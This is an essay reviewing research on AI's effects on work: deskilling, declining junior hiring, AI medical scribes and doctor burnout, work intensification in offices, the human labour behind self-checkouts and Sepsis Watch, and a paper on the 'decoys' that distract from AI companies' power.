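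*Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) cites a customer-support study in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that an AI assistant raised the productivity of novices much more than that of experienced workers. They think the assistant passed on the best workers' methods. A new financial analyst might likewise use an assistant to get examples and explanations that once took months to pick up from colleagues. Higher productivity with the assistant is not the same as skill, but Contractor and Reyes read the customer-support evidence as consistent with real learning.

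### Fewer jobs for beginners

None of this helps people who can't get hired. Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford used payroll records to compare employment across age groups and occupations after the release of ChatGPT. They found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, according to *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* gives the figure as 13%. Both figures measure how far these workers' employment fell behind that of others, not how many lost their jobs. Older workers in the same occupations fared better.

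*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* also describes work by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, who found that junior employment fell relative to senior employment at firms that adopted AI. This was mainly because these firms hired fewer juniors, not because more juniors left. One would expect this from boyd's argument, since people already in a profession stay and fewer newcomers get in.

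Researchers disagree about whether AI is responsible for the slump in junior hiring. Chandar found no systematic difference between occupations more and less exposed to AI in the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of American households. Others point to a general slowdown in hiring, which hits young people hardest because they are the ones looking for a first job. The title of *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) states another objection, about timing. The cause matters because firms start hiring juniors again after an ordinary slump, but they may not if AI now does the junior work.

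### Whether people still need the old skills

In her reply about lamplighters, *“Deskilling” and AI as a Tool*, Laura Hilliger argues that boyd should ask how expertise will change instead of whether it will vanish. New tools might even help people develop mental abilities they didn't know they had. She says doctors will still need to understand the human body and add their expert opinion, but they could save time by looking information up.

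This is a fair description of how many professions have changed, but people may acquire the skill that remains by practising the one that disappears. Few people would miss the ability to write Trio code by hand. But in the coding experiment, the developers who had written it by hand were better at finding faults, and somebody still has to find them when the AI gets the code wrong.

A harder objection for boyd is that machines have improved greatly since she wrote. By late 2026, AI systems often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. The work that boyd left to human experts in 2023 is shrinking. The assistant in the coding experiment was GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and a developer who can't find a fault today could ask a much better one. Where a second machine can reliably check the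 first, as proof-checking software can in mathematics, people may not need to keep the old skill as a backup.

Colonoscopy is different because no alarm sounds when the software misses a growth. In a letter published alongside the one by van de Sande and colleagues, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worry that doctors will look for the software's markings instead of growths. A doctor who does this no longer provides a second check, even if the software never breaks down. Better software would miss fewer growths, and the doctor's own search might eventually add so little that a hospital could stop relying on it. The hospital would have to keep measuring how well its doctors do without AI to know when it had reached that point.

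## How employers bring AI into work and who gains the time saved

When software takes over part of a doctor's work, the hospital has to decide how the doctor will use the time saved. In *Deskilling on the Job*, boyd gives the example of filling in records, which takes up much of a doctor's day and which a machine may take over. She asks whether hospitals will then schedule more surgeries or give doctors more downtime. Based on what employers have done with earlier technologies, she fears they will schedule more surgeries.

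For boyd, efficiency means the best balance between quality and quantity. By that definition, a hospital that performs more operations but performs them worse may not have become more efficient. She is also intrigued by professions that use dull work as a buffer. Filling in forms may let a surgeon recover from more demanding work, so a machine that takes over the forms could also take away that rest, though performing more operations would at least keep the surgeon in practice.

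### Doctors who no longer write their notes

An AI scribe is software that transcribes a doctor's conversation with a patient and drafts a note for the medical record, which the doctor then corrects. Few doctors seem to find paperwork restful, so a scribe probably doesn't tire them by taking away a break. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* cites a finding that 75% of healthcare providers think the electronic record contributes to their burnout. In a survey cited in *Ambient AI Scribe Technology and Perceived Documentation Efficiency Among Surgeons*, surgical trainees said they spent at least 24 hours of an 80-hour week (30%) on the record system.

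Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 outpatient doctors in 14 specialties to use one of two AI scribes or to work as usual. Doctors' ratings of their task load fell by 39.9 points with one scribe and 31.7 with the other, on a scale that runs to 400, and they also felt less exhausted by work. The review *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* counts this trial among the best evidence on the subject.

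The reviewers are much less sure that scribes save time. Across the studies they combined, doctors spent slightly less time on documentation on average, but the plausible results ranged from a large saving to a moderate increase. They also warn that a few commercial products dominate the research, and that burnout might not fall in another clinic that tries a scribe.

*Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* reports on 263 clinicians in six health systems. After 30 days with a scribe, the share with burnout had dropped from 51.9% to 38.8%. Clinicians spent less time on notes after hours and gave patients more of their attention. Urgent access to care also improved, so some of the time saved may have gone to extra patients. The study compared the clinicians only with themselves a month earlier, so part of the improvement may have come from the novelty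 of getting help.

In the simulated primary care visits studied in *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, paperwork took up 36.3% of a visit without a scribe and 11.2% with one. Visits with a scribe were only slightly shorter, and the difference could be due to chance. This suggests that doctors may use the time saved to give patients more attention, which leaves hardly any spare time for a manager to fill.

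Who gains the time saved also depends on when the doctor used to do the paperwork. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* cites a survey of nearly 1,400 emergency doctors in which 31% said they spent more than six hours a week on records after their shifts. An AI scribe that does this work frees the doctor's own time, when the hospital can't easily schedule an operation. Minutes saved during a shift are easier for the employer to take. The researchers hope that small savings per patient will improve doctors' well-being and also let departments treat more patients, but a department can't use the same minute for both.

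On this evidence, scribes give doctors relief more reliably than they save anyone time. A month is too short to learn what a hospital does once it notices time has been saved. To answer boyd's question, researchers would need to track appointments, doctors' hours and mistakes for a year or more.

### Faster work in offices

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations in Denmark for *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) and linked the answers to employment records. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their time on average, but they found no measurable effect on recorded hours or pay. If the savings were real, people spent the time on other work or unrecorded breaks. However, the surveys date from 2023 and 2024, and AI tools have become far more capable since.

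For *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (2026), Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye spent eight months observing work at a US technology company with about 200 employees. The company offered its staff AI tools but didn't require them to use any. Those who did worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and let work spread into more of the day, often without being asked. Writing a prompt took so little effort that people did it at lunch or just before leaving their desks.

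Those small breaks are close to what boyd calls a buffer, and the employees gave them up themselves. boyd's post leads one to expect a manager to tighten the schedule instead. The difference may be smaller than it looks, since people who fear for their jobs have reasons to give up breaks voluntarily. A study of one company also can't show how common the pattern is. But it suggests that, because nobody logs a prompt written over lunch, the Danish records might miss a change.

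### The people who make automation work

Doctors and programmers have more say over their day than most workers. Researchers at Data & Society, the institute boyd founded, have studied workers who have less say. boyd did not write their reports, which examine in detail the kind of employer decision that her post mentions only briefly.

Mateescu and Elish (2019), in *AI in Context*, compared family farms with supermarkets. In early 2018 they did 15 interviews and about ten hours of observation, at a farm machinery show in Kentucky and among unionised supermarket staff and their managers in Los Angeles. Technology companies promised farmers that sensors and software would help them use less fertiliser and harvest more. To get these benefits, farmers had to find a good internet connection, calibrate the sensors and make sense of the data. They could test a new tool only once a season. The tools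 did more to increase efficiency per acre than to save labour. One farmer in Indiana wanted to spend more time in the fields but had concluded that time at the computer was more valuable. Farmers who own their business can at least keep some of the gain, although small farms struggle to recover the cost.

The supermarket research began when one of the researchers put some bananas on a self-checkout machine and was impressed that it recognised them. The attendant laughed and explained that she had seen the bananas and entered the code from her own workstation. Mateescu and Elish call people like her "human infrastructure", because the machine can't work properly without them.

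An attendant may watch six machines at once. She looks for theft and for customers stuck halfway through a purchase, and answers questions from people who gather at her station. One cashier had taught himself to fix jammed cash dispensers, which was not in his job description. A sales manager said the store usually wanted its most experienced cashiers on the machines. So the job had come to need more skill, the opposite of what Braverman called deskilling, but Mateescu and Elish found that employers usually neither acknowledged nor paid for the new skills.

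Managers and cashiers disagreed about the time saved. A store manager said the self-checkout machines freed cashiers to help elsewhere in the shop. Cashiers said the company had cut staff at the front, and one believed that managers deliberately let queues grow until customers gave up and used a machine. Staff at one store were trying to get 30% of shoppers to use the machines. The number of cashier jobs in the United States had gone up, so a count of jobs would have shown no harm. The report shows how an employer can take most of the gain without deskilling anybody, but it draws on too few interviews to establish how often stores behave this way.

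Mateescu and Elish found that retailers had generally accepted losses from theft as inevitable. They had expected stores instead to hold attendants liable for thefts during their shifts, which would have made the attendants another moral crumple zone.

*Repairing Innovation* (2020), by Elish and Watkins, examines Sepsis Watch, a tool that Duke University's health system developed for its emergency department to estimate a patient's risk of sepsis. Sepsis is a deadly complication of infection that doctors can treat but often struggle to diagnose early. According to PS News (2023), the two researchers followed the project for two years.

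Nurses on the hospital's rapid response team passed Sepsis Watch's warnings on to the doctors, some of whom reacted with indifference or suspicion. In *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, the nurse Dina Sarro says that when a doctor asked why the system had picked out a patient, "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm." The nurses used what they knew about the team's schedules and worked out new routines that made the warnings easier to accept. Elish and Watkins call this "repair work" because the system had disrupted working relationships that somebody had to mend. Sepsis Watch stayed in use largely because of the nurses. A study that timed only the doctors would have missed the nurses' work, and could have counted time shifted to them as time saved.

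Nguyen and Mateescu (2024) extended this line of research to tools like ChatGPT in *Generative AI and Labor*, a primer that draws largely on published cases. In one case, Amazon's cashierless checkout relied on nearly 1,000 workers in India to review most of the transactions. Nguyen and Mateescu argue that AI's output sometimes needs a lot of human work before it appears to save any, and that employers can still use AI to justify cutting costs.

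They also think the line between augmentation and automation is thin, and that it depends on "who controls the technology and who has a choice in its use". This is a problem for boyd's two camps, which disagree mainly about how many jobs machines will replace. A drafting tool may help a designer who chooses it but threaten one whose employer imposes it. The primer's description of chatbots as useful mainly for emails, tutoring and general queries has become badly outdated since 2024, but better tools make it more important who controls them.

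### boyd's doubts about the gains

By the time she recorded AI for All Tomorrows in June 2025, boyd doubted that there was much saved time to share. She said it was a "big question mark" whether AI makes people more efficient. She accused managers of using it as an excuse for layoffs that were really meant to cut costs, and as a threat to make the remaining staff work harder. Nguyen and Mateescu discuss the same threat in the podcast *AI Assistant or AI Boss?*. It is difficult to tell from outside a company, though, whether AI caused layoffs or was just an excuse for them, as the dispute over junior hiring shows.

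boyd did not think that every employer behaved this way. Some, she said, were sensibly helping their staff learn the tools and fit them into their work. She also admired filmmakers and biomedical scientists who used AI to get past a point where they were stuck.

boyd had a reason to distrust quick gains even when they are real. She described research at Microsoft on working from home during the pandemic, which found that close teams became stronger while looser ties, such as those between people who met in the cafeteria, fell apart. Companies got excellent results in the short term but lost relationships that bring in new ideas. Her argument about skill is similar, since an organisation can count the extra output at once but may not notice the loss for years. She added that investors were subsidising AI, so its users were paying far less than its true cost. If an employer finds that a tool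 costs less than a salary, the saving may be temporary.

Her talk *We Need an Interventionist Mindset*, from the same year, suggests how to act under this much uncertainty. boyd distinguishes a solution, which is supposed to settle a problem, from an intervention, which somebody has to evaluate and adjust. Her main example of a false solution is the human in the loop, who may be there only to make an AI system look accountable. For instance, people are expected to overrule computerised risk scores but lack the political backing to do it. She would rather design the whole system of people and machines so that a fault does not lead to an accident, and plan for maintenance and repair from the start.

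A hospital that took this approach to AI scribes might keep the number of appointments fixed for six months, check how doctors' hours and errors had changed, and then decide again. But someone has to choose what to try and what counts as success. In the supermarkets, managers made those choices, even though the results affected the cashiers.

### Five decoys

Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026), in *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, are concerned with power on a much larger scale. Boyd's co-authors are Janet Vertesi, Alex Taylor and Benjamin Shestakofsky. They argue that the people who fund and build AI are reorganising markets, infrastructure and labour to their own advantage, and that much criticism of AI unintentionally helps them. It does so by concentrating on "decoys", subjects that draw attention away from this accumulation of money and power. Companies create some decoys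 on purpose, and well-meaning critics create others. The paper describes five:

- The ontological decoy is the debate about what AI really is. Companies benefit from keeping the term vague, because they can then attach it to almost anything.
- The inevitability decoy is the belief that AI's future is already settled, which makes risky investments look necessary.
- The disruption decoy is the argument over how AI will change work, which hides a larger shift of power towards a few companies and investors.
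- The safety decoy reduces safety to technical details or the survival of humanity, and leaves the companies' power alone.
- The regulatory decoy consists of rules that AI companies help to write and that can protect them from competitors.

Vertesi and colleagues treat job loss as part of the disruption decoy. They write that while people debate how many jobs AI will eliminate, companies use AI as cover for ordinary restructuring and move work to countries where it is cheaper and harder to oversee. They accept that research on AI in the workplace is important, but they compare closely studying how people work with an AI tool during changes on this scale to cataloguing the deck chairs on the Titanic.

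Human oversight is not one of the five. The paper mentions it briefly under safety, where it treats Anthropic's resistance to removing humans from decisions about weapons as a more palatable version of the same decoy.

The remark about deck chairs is in tension with boyd's 2023 post, which is about that kind of detail. But the paper doesn't withdraw what she wrote about skill, and its subject is closer to inequality, which she had ranked first.

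Better training and override controls may help, but the four researchers' argument implies that they are a poor substitute for holding companies to account. A nurse who had both would still work for an employer who sets the staffing levels, and would still use a system whose owners answer to investors. As boyd put it when she announced the paper, "we won't create accountability by futzing with the technical affordances". The paper suggests higher taxes on capital gains, stronger antitrust enforcement and an end to tax loopholes that let investors hoard wealth.

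The idea of a decoy is hard to test, because almost any criticism of AI can count as one if it doesn't address money and ownership. The proposed remedies would also leave much of the problem boyd described earlier unsolved. Breaking up an AI company would not give a pilot more practice at flying by hand, or a junior lawyer more corrections from a senior colleague. The paper is mostly about the people who fund and build AI, whereas the employers in the 2023 post mostly buy it. In Los Angeles, cashiers blamed their own company for cutting staff, not the maker of the checkouts. An agreement between the supermarkets and the union on minimum staffing might have helped them sooner than an antitrust case.
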